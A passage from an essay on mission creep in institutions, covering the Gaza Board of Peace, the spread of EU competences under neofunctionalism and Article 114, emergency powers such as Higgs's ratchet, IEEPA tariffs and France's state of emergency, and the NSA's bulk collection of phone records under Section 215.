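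Lawyers differ on whether the resolution rests on Chapter VII. It lacks the paragraph that diplomats also deleted in 1991, and it finds a threat to "regional" peace, while Article 39 practice normally refers to "international" peace. Just Security concludes that an implicit use of Chapter VII is possible but "not entirely clear". Chatham House calls the ambiguity a deliberate concession to a country in the region that did not want a clear Chapter VII precedent next door, but concludes that Chapter VII applies because only that chapter allows the Council to authorise force. Southey treats the point as settled and asks whether the Council may delegate so much with so little oversight. The missing paragraph is harder to dismiss than the word "regional", which seems a weak objection because the Council authorised the Haiti operation, expressly under Chapter VII, after finding a threat to peace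 "in the region".

Two months later the Board's scope had changed. The charter that governments signed on 22 January 2026 does not mention Gaza and gives the Board the mission of securing peace "in areas affected or threatened by conflict" (Magid, 2026, *Full text*). It names Trump himself as chairman, rather than whoever is American president. He has final authority over what the charter means and decides every second year whether the Board continues. He can therefore broaden the description of the Board's mission alone, without the nine votes the Council needs to broaden its own phrase.

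Whether this is mission creep depends on which mandate is meant. Governments may found any organisation they like, and those that signed did so openly. They could not extend the Council's authority beyond Gaza, and they haven't. Just Security's *Establishing the Board of Peace* (2026) notes that the Board cannot compel even its own members, and that it could not send a force elsewhere without a new Council decision or the host state's consent. The remaining complaint is that Council members consented to a temporary administration in one territory, but their vote lent standing to a permanent organisation with worldwide aims. Wisdorff's briefing for the European Parliament, *The Board of Peace*, reports that the EU stayed out because of "serious doubts" about the charter.

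The Board has not yet taken on its wider role. Wisdorff found that by July 2026 governments had pledged about $17 billion and paid very little of it. In June Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, said that the Board would become an international nongovernmental organisation. Hassan (2026), in *Board Up Donald Trump's Failed Board of Peace*, suspects that this change may be meant to escape oversight by Congress. According to the Washington Institute's *The Board of Peace*, the lack of progress in Gaza makes a global role unlikely.

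On 29 November 2026, Israel agreed to admit the first foreign troops to Gaza as an "initial pilot". Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) quotes Israel's foreign ministry as saying they have "one mission: disarming Hamas". The troops will come from Morocco and Uganda. AsiaOne's *Board of Peace officials brief Trump and UN on Gaza developments* (2026) reports that the Palestinian committee meant to run the territory is still waiting to enter, and that the Board's envoy, Nickolay Mladenov, told the Council on 30 November that both Israel and Hamas were to blame for the delays.

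Under its charter, the Board will dissolve on 31 December 2027 unless the chairman renews it by 21 November that year. The Council's authorisation also expires on 31 December 2027. China or Russia could veto an extension of the authorisation, but neither has a say in whether the Board continues.

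## How European integration spread from one field to the next

The European Union (EU) has a court that can annul its laws, whereas no court can strike down a Security Council resolution. The EU's treaties also list the fields in which it may act. Yet its scope has grown much further than the Council's. In 1952 six countries (Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany) put their coal and steel industries under a joint body called the High Authority. The EU now has 27 members and makes rules on subjects from asylum to car emissions.

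Governments signed and ratified a new treaty for each large step, so much of this growth was not mission creep. But if each step makes the next one hard to refuse, governments can end up approving a mandate they would have rejected at the start. Between treaties, the EU has also made rules in fields where no treaty gave it a specific power, a practice lawyers call competence creep.

### The theory of spillover

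The political scientist Ernst Haas based the best-known explanation on the coal and steel community. His *The Uniting of Europe* (1958) started neofunctionalism, a school of thought whose central idea is spillover.

If governments drop the tariffs and quotas on one another's steel, a national railway can restore the barrier by charging more to carry foreign steel. The common market in steel works properly only if governments also agree on transport, and that agreement will expose a problem in some third field. Haas called this the "expansive logic of sector integration" and expected it to reach the whole economy. Later scholars named it functional spillover, meaning pressure to extend authority into a second field because the first cannot be managed without it. The centrifuge inspectors who started counting rotors faced the same pressure, which did not depend on anyone's ambition.

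Haas did not think technical problems would be enough by themselves. He argued that steel firms and trade unions would begin lobbying the High Authority as well as their own ministries, and that those that gained from its decisions would want more of them. Leon Lindberg, who studied the European Economic Community (EEC) in 1963, paid more attention to civil servants. The EEC was the broader common market that the six countries had launched in 1958, and its committees brought thousands of national officials into regular contact. Lindberg expected these officials to get used to looking for European solutions. This pressure from interest groups and national officials is called political spillover.

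The third pressure, cultivated spillover, comes from the institution's own staff. Officials at the High Authority, and later at the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, not only carried out what governments had agreed but also brokered deals in which a government gave way on one subject and gained on another. Such deals tend to bring in more subjects. Lindberg also expected the Commission to win over national officials and interest groups through "informal co-optation". Unlike functional spillover, cultivated spillover depends on staff who want a larger role for their institution.

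Niemann and Schmitter (2009), in *Neofunctionalism*, offer a better example of functional spillover than steel. In the 1980s, governments set out to complete a single market in which people could move freely. A country that stops checking passports at its borders with its neighbours depends on their checks at the outer frontier, so it wants a common visa policy. It also wants common asylum rules, because otherwise a person refused in one country can apply in the next. The same reasoning led to police cooperation, including the agency Europol. Niemann and Schmitter add that such pressure works only if the people in charge find it convincing.

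### Haas's doubts and the case for governments

Haas at first thought spillover was more or less automatic. He predicted that a European political community would emerge before the end of the EEC's twelve-year transitional period. But in 1965 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, paralysed the EEC by withdrawing his ministers from its meetings. By the mid-1970s Haas was calling his theory obsolete. In 2004, though, he wrote that revised versions had given it "a new lease on life".

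Lindberg had been more careful from the beginning. He held that spillover required a task with strong links to other fields and member states that wanted to continue integrating. Schmitter, a former student of Haas, later described how governments can, instead of extending an institution into a new field, give it more authority within its existing one, set up a separate body for the new job, or withdraw from what they had already agreed. An institution may therefore face real functional pressure and still keep its original scope.

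Rival scholars, including Stanley Hoffmann in the 1960s and Andrew Moravcsik in the 1990s, argue that states hand over powers when this suits them and refuse when it doesn't, whatever officials in Brussels want. The history of the coal and steel community, from which Haas drew his theory, supports them rather well. Alter and Steinberg (2007), in *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community*, followed it through all fifty years and found that governments regularly ignored its rules. Railways went on charging discriminatory rates, which left the steel market with the defect Haas described, but governments tolerated this and rejected a proposal for a transport community.

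In 1959, when Europe had too much coal, the High Authority asked governments to declare a "manifest crisis", which would have let it set production quotas. France, Germany and Italy refused. Governments did declare one for steel in 1981, after spending years and a great deal of money on national rescues. Alter and Steinberg give several reasons for the change, including one that matters for designing an enforcer. The founding treaty had a sunset clause, which would end the community in 2002 unless it was renewed, so governments could give the Commission extraordinary powers without fearing that it would keep them. When steel went into recession again in the early 1990s, governments refused to make another declaration, and the community closed on schedule.

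This is good evidence against automatic spillover. It is weaker evidence about the EEC, whose common market affected far more of its members' laws than coal and steel did. Later neofunctionalists also point out that de Gaulle, and Margaret Thatcher after him, slowed the growth of European authority without stopping it. The two accounts are more compatible than the dispute between their proponents suggests. Links between fields make it harder to keep an institution's scope unchanged, and governments decide whether to accept that difficulty. It was small for discriminatory railway rates but would have been large for open borders without common visas. Governments could also choose a form of cooperation with fewer such links, as the founders of the European Free Trade Association did in 1960.

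### Powers that cut across fields

Under the principle of conferral, now in Article 5(2) of the Treaty on European Union, the EU may act only within the powers that its member states gave it in the treaties. This resembles the principle of speciality that stopped the WHO from asking about nuclear weapons. But the treaties also contain two powers that are not tied to any one field, which make conferral much less strict than it sounds.

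Article 352 lets the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the member states, adopt a measure needed to reach one of the treaties' objectives even if the treaties have not provided the power to do so. The Council must be unanimous. In 1979, for instance, ministers used the clause's predecessor to protect wild birds, years before the treaties had a chapter on the environment.

Article 114 allows the EU to replace different national rules with a common one (harmonisation) on almost any subject if this improves the working of the internal market. Tax, the free movement of persons and employees' rights are the only exceptions. Since 1987 the Council has been able to use this power by qualified majority, so a government can lose the vote and still have to apply the law.

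The Lisbon Treaty, in force since 2009, tried to contain all this. It sorted policy fields into categories and confirmed that in education, health and culture the EU may support national policy but not harmonise it. Garben (2019), in *Competence Creep Revisited*, explains why the limits leaked. Each one binds only the article in which it stands. The ban on harmonising health law applies to the article on health, so the EU can still harmonise rules that affect health if it uses Article 114 and can show a benefit to the market. The EU did this with its directive on patients' rights. (A directive is an EU law that member states must put into their own legislation.)

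Article 352 is the exception, because since the Lisbon Treaty it cannot be used to harmonise laws where the treaties forbid harmonisation. Germany's constitutional court went further and required both houses of the German parliament to approve any use of the clause. By 2017 Garben had counted only about fourteen acts based on it since Lisbon, none very notable. The requirements for unanimity and national approval seem to have limited the use of this very broad power, though lawmakers who could use Article 114 instead had little reason to use it.

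Garben attributes the spread of integration to overlapping policy fields and the strategies of national governments, rather than to a power-hungry Brussels. A law on almost anything touches several fields, so a strict division of subjects between levels of government is bound to fail. National governments also play what political scientists call two-level games, in which a minister negotiates with both foreign colleagues and a parliament at home, and can use one negotiation to get around the other. A reform that would be unpopular at home is easier to pass if the minister can say that Europe requires it, even though the minister may have helped write the requirement.

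Higher education is her clearest example. Governments barred the EU from harmonising their university systems, but then reorganised them into a common sequence of bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees through the Bologna Process, which rests on two declarations with no formal legal effect. During the debt crisis, governments and the Commission attached conditions to rescue loans that covered pensions, health care and wage-setting, all generally seen as national matters.

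Garben therefore worries least about laws made under Article 114, the usual target of complaints, because the Commission, the Council and the elected European Parliament all have to deal with them in the open. She worries more about court rulings, recommendations and agreements between governments, which mostly bypass parliaments. In the Bosman case, for example, the EU's Court of Justice rejected the argument that sport was a national matter and so overturned football's transfer system. Judged by the four questions asked of the IMF, law-making under Article 114 does well on who decided and on visibility. It does worse on whether the principals can undo the result, because a government that has lost a vote needs a majority and a Commission proposal to reverse the law.

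### Tobacco, wages and the limits of judges

In 2000, the Court of Justice for the first time annulled a harmonising law because it exceeded the EU's powers. The law, a 1998 directive, banned most tobacco advertising and sponsorship. The treaty's article on health ruled out harmonisation, so the EU had adopted the directive under its internal market powers. Germany, which had been outvoted, sued.

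The judges accepted part of the market argument. If one country bans cigarette advertisements in magazines and its neighbour does not, magazines can't cross the border freely, so a common ban would help trade. But the directive also covered posters, cinema advertisements, and the parasols and ashtrays in cafés, and the judges saw no way that banning those would help trade in them. They annulled the whole directive, reasoning that without a real threshold the legislature's powers would be "practically unlimited".

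The threshold was easy to meet. Weatherill (2011) found in *The Limits of Legislative Harmonization Ten Years after Tobacco Advertising* that almost everyone who challenged a harmonising law in the following decade lost. The judges' test depends on adjectives and adverbs, since a law must "genuinely" aim to improve the market, a distortion of competition must be "appreciable", and a future obstacle to trade must be "likely". Lawmakers learned to put these words into their texts, so case law meant to limit the EU became a "drafting guide" for it. Weatherill also asks how a judge could show that a predicted obstacle was not likely. Once a law passes the test, public health may be a decisive factor in what it requires.

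He blames the treaty's vague wording as well as opportunism. The judges knew that the Commission had redrafted the tobacco directive more than once to stress the market and play down health, but they chose not to rely on this evidence of motive. There is a sound reason for that choice, since the many governments and members of parliament who vote for a law have different motives. But ignoring motives lets a well-advised drafter get almost anything through.

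Article 114 is still being stretched. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (2026) submitted observations in Hungary's case against the European Media Freedom Act, which was pending in January 2026. The Act sets common rules for newspapers and broadcasters as services in the internal market. The group supports the law, and the threat to independent media is real, but it is rather odd to protect press freedom by regulating trade.

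An explicit exclusion should be easier to enforce than a vague threshold. The treaties exclude pay and the right of association from the EU's power to set minimum standards for working conditions. The EU nevertheless adopted a directive on adequate minimum wages in 2022, and Denmark, supported by Sweden, asked the Court to annul it. In January 2025 the Advocate General, who advises the Court, recommended annulling the whole directive, according to Müller and Schulten's *Minimum wages in Europe*.

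On 11 November 2025 the judges annulled two provisions. One listed criteria, such as purchasing power and productivity, that countries with a statutory minimum wage had to consider when setting it. The other stopped countries that index the wage automatically from lowering it. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *The Court confirms the validity of a large part of the Directive* (2025), both interfered directly in the determination of pay. The judges upheld the rest, including the duty to promote collective bargaining. They reasoned that if the exclusion covered every measure with some effect on pay, the EU's power over working conditions would have no substance.

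Denmark gained little from its partial victory. It has no statutory minimum wage, so the annulled provisions never applied to it, while the bargaining provisions it had specifically attacked survived.

A year later the judges applied similar reasoning to climate policy. Poland had challenged seven laws, including one that in effect ends sales of new petrol cars from 2035. It argued that the laws were mainly about tax or reshaped its energy supply, so they needed a unanimous vote in the Council. On 12 November 2026 the Court of Justice of the EU rejected all seven challenges. Its press release, *Treibhausgasemissionen* (2026), explains that judges must go by a law's aim and content, not its likely effects, which are speculative.

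In the WHO case, a subject's effects on an organisation's field were not enough to bring it within the organisation's mandate. In the Danish and Polish cases, a law could affect a protected field without being barred. Both positions are defensible, since nearly everything affects nearly everything else. But the second means that an exclusion protects a field only from laws aimed at it. The Court has given the European Central Bank similar latitude over its bond purchases.

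Lisbon's other safeguard gives national parliaments a say on subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where member states cannot do the job well enough themselves. Weatherill welcomed this because judges had done so little, but he thought the details were poorly designed. The French National Assembly has since sued over the EU's asylum and migration laws. In June 2026, Advocate General Ćapeta advised the judges to reject the action (Court of Justice of the EU, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-553/24*, 2026).

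### Article 122 and the defence loans

Unlike Article 114, which requires the European Parliament's agreement, Article 122 does not involve the Parliament. It lets the Council act on a Commission proposal when member states face economic difficulties, and grant financial help to a state in trouble because of "exceptional occurrences beyond its control". The Council judges how exceptional an occurrence must be, though its judgment can be challenged in court. The European Parliament's *Legal bases in Article 122 TFEU* (2025) describes the article as the basis of an EU "emergency law" and notes that it has won praise for allowing quick reactions.

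The Council used Article 122 in the pandemic for SURE, a loan scheme to protect jobs, and again for emergency measures when energy prices soared. In 2025 it used the article for Security Action for Europe (SAFE), which lends member states up to €150 billion to buy weapons. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), a legal commentary site, there is a trend of relying on emergency powers without parliamentary involvement.

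The argument for haste had some merit, with Russia at war in Ukraine and European arsenals low. But the EU had made defence investment a central aim in a strategy paper of March 2022, three years before the proposal, so it is hard to call the need exceptional. The loans' long maturities also suggest that the scheme is as much industrial policy as crisis relief. Finabel (2026), a body that promotes cooperation among European armies, treats the dispute as a test of where Article 122 ends and the treaties' ordinary powers, such as the one over industry, begin.

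The Parliament sued in August 2025 but asked that the regulation stay in effect during the case, since most of its members did not object to the loans themselves. In May 2026 the case was still pending, and Eunews (2026) reported the Commission's view that Article 122 was the "sole and appropriate" legal basis. By June officials were already arguing over a successor, according to Euronews' *The path to SAFE II* (2026). The first round of lending ended in October with the approval of €5.4 billion for Hungary.

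## Emergency powers: expansion in a crisis and partial return

Article 122 lets EU governments bypass the elected Parliament in exceptional circumstances. National governments usually hold far wider emergency powers, which legislatures grant on the understanding that they will end with the emergency. Some end on time, others survive in a weaker form, and a few stay in use for decades. Writers call it a ratchet when powers expand in a crisis and then shrink only partly.

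### Higgs's ratchet

The economic historian Robert Higgs gave the idea its best-known form in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of the growth of American government. He drew a single crisis as a line on a graph of government's size over time. Lanke (2014), a blogger who reviewed the book, quotes its names for the five stages:

1. **Precrisis normality.** Government grows at its ordinary rate.
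2. **Expansion.** War or depression strikes, the public demands action, and officials take on new tasks and powers.
3. **Maturity.** The new powers stay at their peak while the crisis lasts.
4. **Retrenchment.** The crisis ends and officials dismantle part of what they built.
5. **Postcrisis normality.** Ordinary growth resumes, but from a higher level than government would have reached without the crisis.

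Higgs argued that governments expand in a crisis partly because conscription and price controls hide costs that taxpayers would notice if the government had to pay market rates. He thought government shrinks only partway afterward because of what the crisis leaves behind, including agencies, court rulings that upheld emergency laws, and above all a public used to a larger government. In his account, a crisis alone is not enough to cause expansion. During the depression of the 1890s, American leaders still believed in small government and mostly refused to expand it.

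Some of his admirers go further. Mises Wire, a libertarian site, summarises the ratchet by saying that government retrenches but "never to the same level as before". American budget records fit this claim only loosely. Federal spending was just under 10 percent of national income in 1940, about 43 percent in 1944 and about 11 percent in 1948, so nearly all of the wartime rise disappeared within three years of peace. The Depression fits the claim better, since spending as a share of national income was already about three times as high in 1940 as in 1930.

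It is also hard to say how much government would have grown without the crises. According to the Independent Institute, which publishes Higgs's book, the US government was three to six times as large in the 1980s as in 1900 by conventional measures. But Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the largest governments in the world, so some of the American growth would probably have happened anyway.

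Higgs cared more about the scope of government's authority than about its spending, and a statute can stay in force for decades without costing anything. His model is therefore easier to test by following one law over time than by tracking spending.

### A wartime law that outlived its war

Between 1916 and the end of 1917, Congress passed 22 statutes that let the president take control of private property for the war effort. One was the Trading with the Enemy Act, whose section 5(b) allowed him to "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" many financial dealings with foreign countries. Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024) trace its history over the next sixty years in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*.

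Congress ended many of the war powers in 1921 but spared this act because the government still held a lot of property it had seized from enemy aliens. In March 1933, President Franklin Roosevelt took office during a banking panic and used section 5(b) to close every bank in the country. His authority to do so was doubtful because the United States was not at war and most of the transactions he stopped were domestic. Congress approved his action three days later, after the House debated the bill for 38 minutes without printed copies. The new text extended the president's powers to "any other period of national emergency" that he declared. In 1941 Congress added the power to take permanent ownership of foreign property.

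Emergency powers did not shrink after 1945 as expected. President Truman declared an emergency over Korea in 1950, and his successors used it to impose sanctions on Cuba, Vietnam and Cambodia. In 1968 Lyndon Johnson used it to limit American companies' investment abroad, which had nothing to do with Korea. Richard Nixon declared a new emergency in 1971 and put a 10 percent surcharge on imports.

In the 1970s, a Senate committee found that the country had technically been in an emergency since March 1933. Four declarations were in effect, and at least 470 statutes gave the president special powers without a time limit. Congress knew about most of the steps in this expansion and had approved several, so only part of the growth was mission creep. Johnson's use of the Korean emergency comes closest to it.

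Congress then cut back emergency powers, contrary to the strong version of the ratchet. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended the old emergencies, with a temporary exception for section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act (TWEA), and set rules for new ones. In 1977 Congress confined TWEA to wartime again and passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) for peacetime. IEEPA's powers were narrower, and a president could use them only against an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that came mostly from abroad. The responsible House committee wrote that emergencies are "by their nature rare and brief".

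### Renewal by notice

The 1976 act requires a president to announce an emergency publicly and to name the statutes he intends to use. The emergency then ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026).

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026, of which 47 were clearly still in force. Several others are of uncertain status because no president renewed or formally ended them. On 26 August Donald Trump declared another, over the security of the electricity grid, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Declares a National Emergency* (2026). He had declared one on the same subject in 2020, and nobody formally ended it.

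The oldest national emergency still in force dates from 14 November 1979, when Iranian militants were holding American embassy staff hostage. The hostages came home in January 1981. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026), a notice about a page long, renewed the emergency on 3 November for a forty-eighth year. The stated reasons are that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and that the two countries are still carrying out the agreements of 1981. *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* (Zhang, 2026) reported the twenty-fifth renewal of the emergency declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Barack Obama ended the main provisions of an emergency concerning Iraq in 2014 but left the declaration in place, and presidents have renewed it every year since.

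The yearly deadline does little to limit emergency powers because the president, who holds them, also decides whether to renew them. As a check, Congress gave itself the right to end any emergency by a vote of both houses, without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that such votes were unconstitutional, so Congress now has to pass a resolution that the president can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and Congress fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him. The president can therefore use a veto to keep his own emergency powers, unlike in the UN Security Council, where a veto can end a time-limited power by blocking its renewal.

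Some emergencies do end. George W. Bush's declaration after Hurricane Katrina lasted less than two months, and in April 2023 President Biden signed a resolution that ended the Covid-19 emergency. Sanctions emergencies over South Africa, Haiti and Panama ended as well. Congress has also supported presidents' use of emergency powers more than this history suggests. Casey and colleagues note that it often directed presidents to use IEEPA for sanctions, and that until 2023 it had never tried to end an emergency declared under the act.

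For a long time presidents also restrained themselves. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) found only five declarations before 2019 that did not rely on IEEPA, all of which followed sudden events. According to The Spokesman-Review, presidents declared about seven emergencies per four-year term between 1981 and 2025. Trump declared nine between January and July 2025. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) argues that many of these emergencies are doubtful. Its main example is the energy emergency, which the administration declared over a supply shortage while it was blocking wind farms.

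### Tariffs and the word "regulate"

In February 2025 Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs on goods from Canada, Mexico and China, citing drug trafficking. In April he declared a separate emergency over the trade deficit and imposed tariffs of at least 10 percent on almost every trading partner. Tariffs on some Chinese goods reached 145 percent, according to the American Society of International Law. No president had used IEEPA to impose a tariff in the 48 years since Congress passed it. The act lets a president "regulate" imports but doesn't mention tariffs or duties, so the case depended on whether regulating imports includes taxing them.

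On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court decided by six votes to three that presidents cannot use IEEPA to set tariffs. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) sets out the reasoning. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that people do not usually think of regulating as including taxation, and that the government could not point to any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. IEEPA lists "regulate" beside eight other verbs, such as "block" and "prohibit", none of which lets the president raise revenue. The act also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so reading "regulate" to include taxing would have made part of the act unconstitutional.

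The government argued that a president who may ban imports altogether must also be allowed to take milder measures. The judges answered that tariffs are "different in kind, not degree" from the act's other powers. Koops's account of function creep relies on the same distinction.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh's dissent relies on history. When importers challenged Nixon's surcharge, a customs appeals court ruled in 1975 that "regulate" in the older act covered it. Congress used the same word in IEEPA two years later, presumably knowing about the ruling. This is the dissent's best argument, and the case was closer than the vote suggests. But the majority thought that one expressly limited decision by a lower court had not settled the word's meaning. The House committee's report also shows that Congress wrote IEEPA to cut back presidential power, so it would be odd if the act let the president tax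 every import.

Three of the six judges in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress for a power of great economic or political importance. The other three thought that reading the statute in the ordinary way was enough. In line with Higgs's argument, Justice Neil Gorsuch warned that without the doctrine, powers that Congress hands over "may prove almost impossible for Congress to retrieve".

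The ruling limited the means a president may use and did not decide whether a trade deficit is an emergency. Trump ended the IEEPA tariffs the same day and announced a 10 percent tariff on imports from all countries under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. The law firm Paul Weiss reports that he announced an increase to 15 percent a day later and also ordered new investigations under section 301, which can lead to longer-lasting tariffs. No president had used section 122 before. It concerns balance-of-payments deficits, and the government had told an appeals court in the IEEPA litigation that the section had no obvious application to trade deficits.

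Trump also kept using IEEPA to deny duty-free entry to small parcels, and in March he renewed the trade-deficit emergency although its tariffs were gone. Kavanaugh had predicted that the ruling might not restrain presidents much, but it did take some power from the executive. Section 122 caps the rate at 15 percent and the duration at 150 days, and section 301 requires an investigation first. The power the government had claimed under IEEPA had no such limits.

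### France's emergency becomes ordinary law

On the night of 13 November 2015, gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris. The government declared a state of emergency under a 1955 law written for the war in Algeria. Without asking a judge, the interior minister could now order house arrests, and prefects, the central government's local representatives, could order house searches. Under French law, a state of emergency can last beyond twelve days only with parliament's approval, and parliament extended this one six times. President François Hollande announced on 14 July 2016 that it would end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and parliament then passed one of those six extensions.

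The 1955 law allowed house arrest for threats to public order in general, not only for terrorism. Two weeks after the attacks, the authorities confined 24 environmental activists to stop them from protesting at the Paris climate conference. France's highest administrative court accepted the argument that the police were too busy with terrorism to handle violent demonstrations. By May 2017, Amnesty International had counted 639 orders keeping named people away from protests, 574 of them concerning demonstrations against a labour reform. Parliament had voted for the emergency because of terrorist attacks, so these uses were mission creep in substance, even though the law's wording permitted them.

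The emergency ended on 1 November 2017, two days after a new anti-terrorism law had moved versions of four of its powers into ordinary law:

| Emergency power | Version in the 2017 law |
|---|---|
| House searches on a prefect's order | Searches only with a judge's permission |
| House arrest for up to twelve hours a day | An order to stay within an area no smaller than one's town, for at most a year in total |
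| Closing places of worship | Closure for up to six months, if they promote terrorism |
| Security zones with restricted access | Security zones around events at risk of terrorism |

The government argued that the threat had not ended and that it could not lift the emergency without a replacement. Its critics replied that people whom no court had convicted would now face restrictions in normal times. Both points are accurate. The new powers were weaker than the emergency powers and, because they were limited to terrorism, would not have applied to the climate activists. They were also stronger than the ordinary powers of the minister and the prefects before 2015. Parliament had set them to expire at the end of 2020, then extended them, and made them permanent in July 2021.

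### Emergencies and democratic decline

France and the United States remained democracies under their emergencies, but two countries are too few to tell how often emergencies do lasting damage. In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), the political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney compared years with and without a state of emergency in 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016, and found that democracies were 75 percent more likely to erode under an emergency. That is a relative increase, so if the risk in an ordinary year were 4 percent, it would be 7 percent in an emergency year, and most emergencies would still pass without erosion.

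Democratic decline may also lead to emergency declarations. A leader who already intends to weaken the courts and the press has a reason to declare an emergency, and a war or an economic collapse can cause both the declaration and the decline. In Turkey, President Erdoğan's government ruled by emergency decree for two years after the failed coup of July 2016, dismissed more than 100,000 public employees, and won a referendum that expanded the president's powers. Turkish democracy had been weakening for years before the coup attempt. The emergency probably sped up the decline, but researchers who compare years with and without emergencies can easily attribute the whole decline to it. They can adjust for measurable threats and trends, but not for a leader's intentions.

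The pandemic offered a somewhat cleaner test, because the virus reached nearly every country whatever its leaders wanted. Amanda Edgell and colleagues recorded violations of democratic standards, such as limits on the press or legislatures, in 144 countries' responses to Covid-19, and found that the violations were not associated with lower death rates. Governments that violated the standards may also have under-reported deaths, but that would have made the violations look more effective, so it cannot explain the finding.

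India's 1975 emergency shows that leaders can have a personal motive for declaring one, and that emergency powers can end up narrower than they were before the crisis. On 12 June 1975 a court annulled Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's election to parliament. Thirteen days later her government declared an emergency on the ground of "internal disturbance". It jailed opponents and censored newspapers. She called an election in 1977 and lost it. The next year her successors amended the constitution to replace "internal disturbance" with "armed rebellion" and to require parliament to renew any emergency every six months by a two-thirds vote of those present.

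## Security agencies: secret interpretation and later legalisation

Unlike a government declaring an emergency, which has to act in public, a security agency can widen its powers secretly by adopting a broad reading of one word in its statute and classifying that reading. If the practice leaks, the legislature has to decide whether to keep a programme that is already running and that the agency calls vital. Legislators then tend to write at least part of the practice into law.

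Under the definition of mission creep, only the secret interpretation counts, because the later law is an open decision by those entitled to make it. But they decide late, when refusing means shutting down something that investigators already rely on.

### Section 215 and the word "relevant"

Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Section 215 let the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a panel of federal judges that mostly works in secret, to order a business to hand over "any tangible things" for a terrorism or espionage investigation. From 2006 the FBI had to show reasonable grounds to believe that the things were relevant to an authorised investigation. Most readers of the statute would have expected it to cover records about a suspect, such as hotel bills.

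The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, had already been collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk since October 2001, on President Bush's orders and without a court's approval. The records showed which numbers were in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. In May 2006 government lawyers persuaded the surveillance court to authorize this collection under Section 215. They argued that the whole set of records was relevant because analysts find unknown terrorists by tracing links between numbers and can't know in advance which links will matter. The court then ordered phone companies to deliver all their call records daily, and renewed the orders about every ninety days.

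The court allowed analysts to search a number only if they had a reasonable suspicion that it was linked to terrorism, but they could then follow its contacts outwards for three steps. If every number had 40 contacts and none overlapped, a single search could take in about 65,000 numbers. In 2009 the court found that the NSA had been breaking the search rules since the programme began.

The intelligence committees in Congress knew about the programme, but their members could not discuss it in public. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that when Americans learn how the government has secretly interpreted the act, "they will be stunned and they will be angry". At a public hearing in March 2013 he asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir". Three months later The Guardian published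 one of the court's orders, which Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked. The surveillance court did not write an opinion explaining its broad reading of "relevant" until after the order was published.

In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Section 215 did not authorise the bulk collection of phone records. The judges reasoned that records must be relevant to a particular investigation, and that the government was storing these in case they became useful to a future one. The government also argued that Congress had accepted its reading by renewing Section 215 in 2010 and 2011. The judges replied that Congress could not have approved a programme that many of its members didn't know about. International lawyers reason in a similar way when they ask whether a state's silence shows agreement with how others apply a treaty.

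In June 2013 the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, defended the programme by saying that the phone records and a second programme, described below, had together helped to disrupt more than 50 terrorist plots. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal watchdog with access to classified files, reviewed the cases credited to the phone records. In 2014 it reported that it had found none involving a threat to the United States in which the records made a concrete difference to the outcome. The closest was the case of a San Diego taxi driver who had sent about $8,500 to a Somali militant group. Officials had a better argument in a case from before the programme existed. One of the September 11 hijackers had phoned a known al-Qaida house in Yemen from San Diego, and call records might have shown where he was. The board thought that investigators could have learned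 this with an ordinary, targeted request.

Congress replaced the programme in June 2015 with the USA Freedom Act. Phone companies would keep their own records, and to obtain them the government had to name a specific term, such as a phone number, and could follow contacts for only two steps. Congress therefore legalised part of what the NSA had done and prohibited the rest. Collection remained large, with about 40 targets producing more than 151 million records in 2016. In 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting everything it had received under the new law, because phone companies had sent records it had no right to hold, and by early 2019 it had stopped using the system. PCLOB later found that the system had led to one significant investigation in four years, at a cost of roughly $100 million.

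Section 215 lapsed in March 2020 because the House and Senate did not agree on a renewal. The Senate passed an amended version in May, but the House dropped its vote after President Trump threatened a veto. The FBI lost other uses of the section, but the NSA had already stopped collecting phone records under it, which surely made the lapse easier to tolerate. The law reverted to a narrower power from before 2001, except for older investigations. The government still uses the remaining authority heavily. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American spy agencies, counts 268,369 unique identifiers in information collected under business-records orders in 2025, up from 63,260 the year before.

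### Section 702 and searches for Americans

Bush's October 2001 orders had also let the NSA listen to some international calls and read emails without the warrants that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 required. The New York Times revealed this in December 2005. Congress passed a temporary law in 2007 and a lasting one in 2008. The 2008 law added Section 702 to FISA and protected phone companies from lawsuits over the help they had already given. Of the American cases, this comes closest to simple legalisation after the fact, though Congress also gave judges a role that Bush had denied them.

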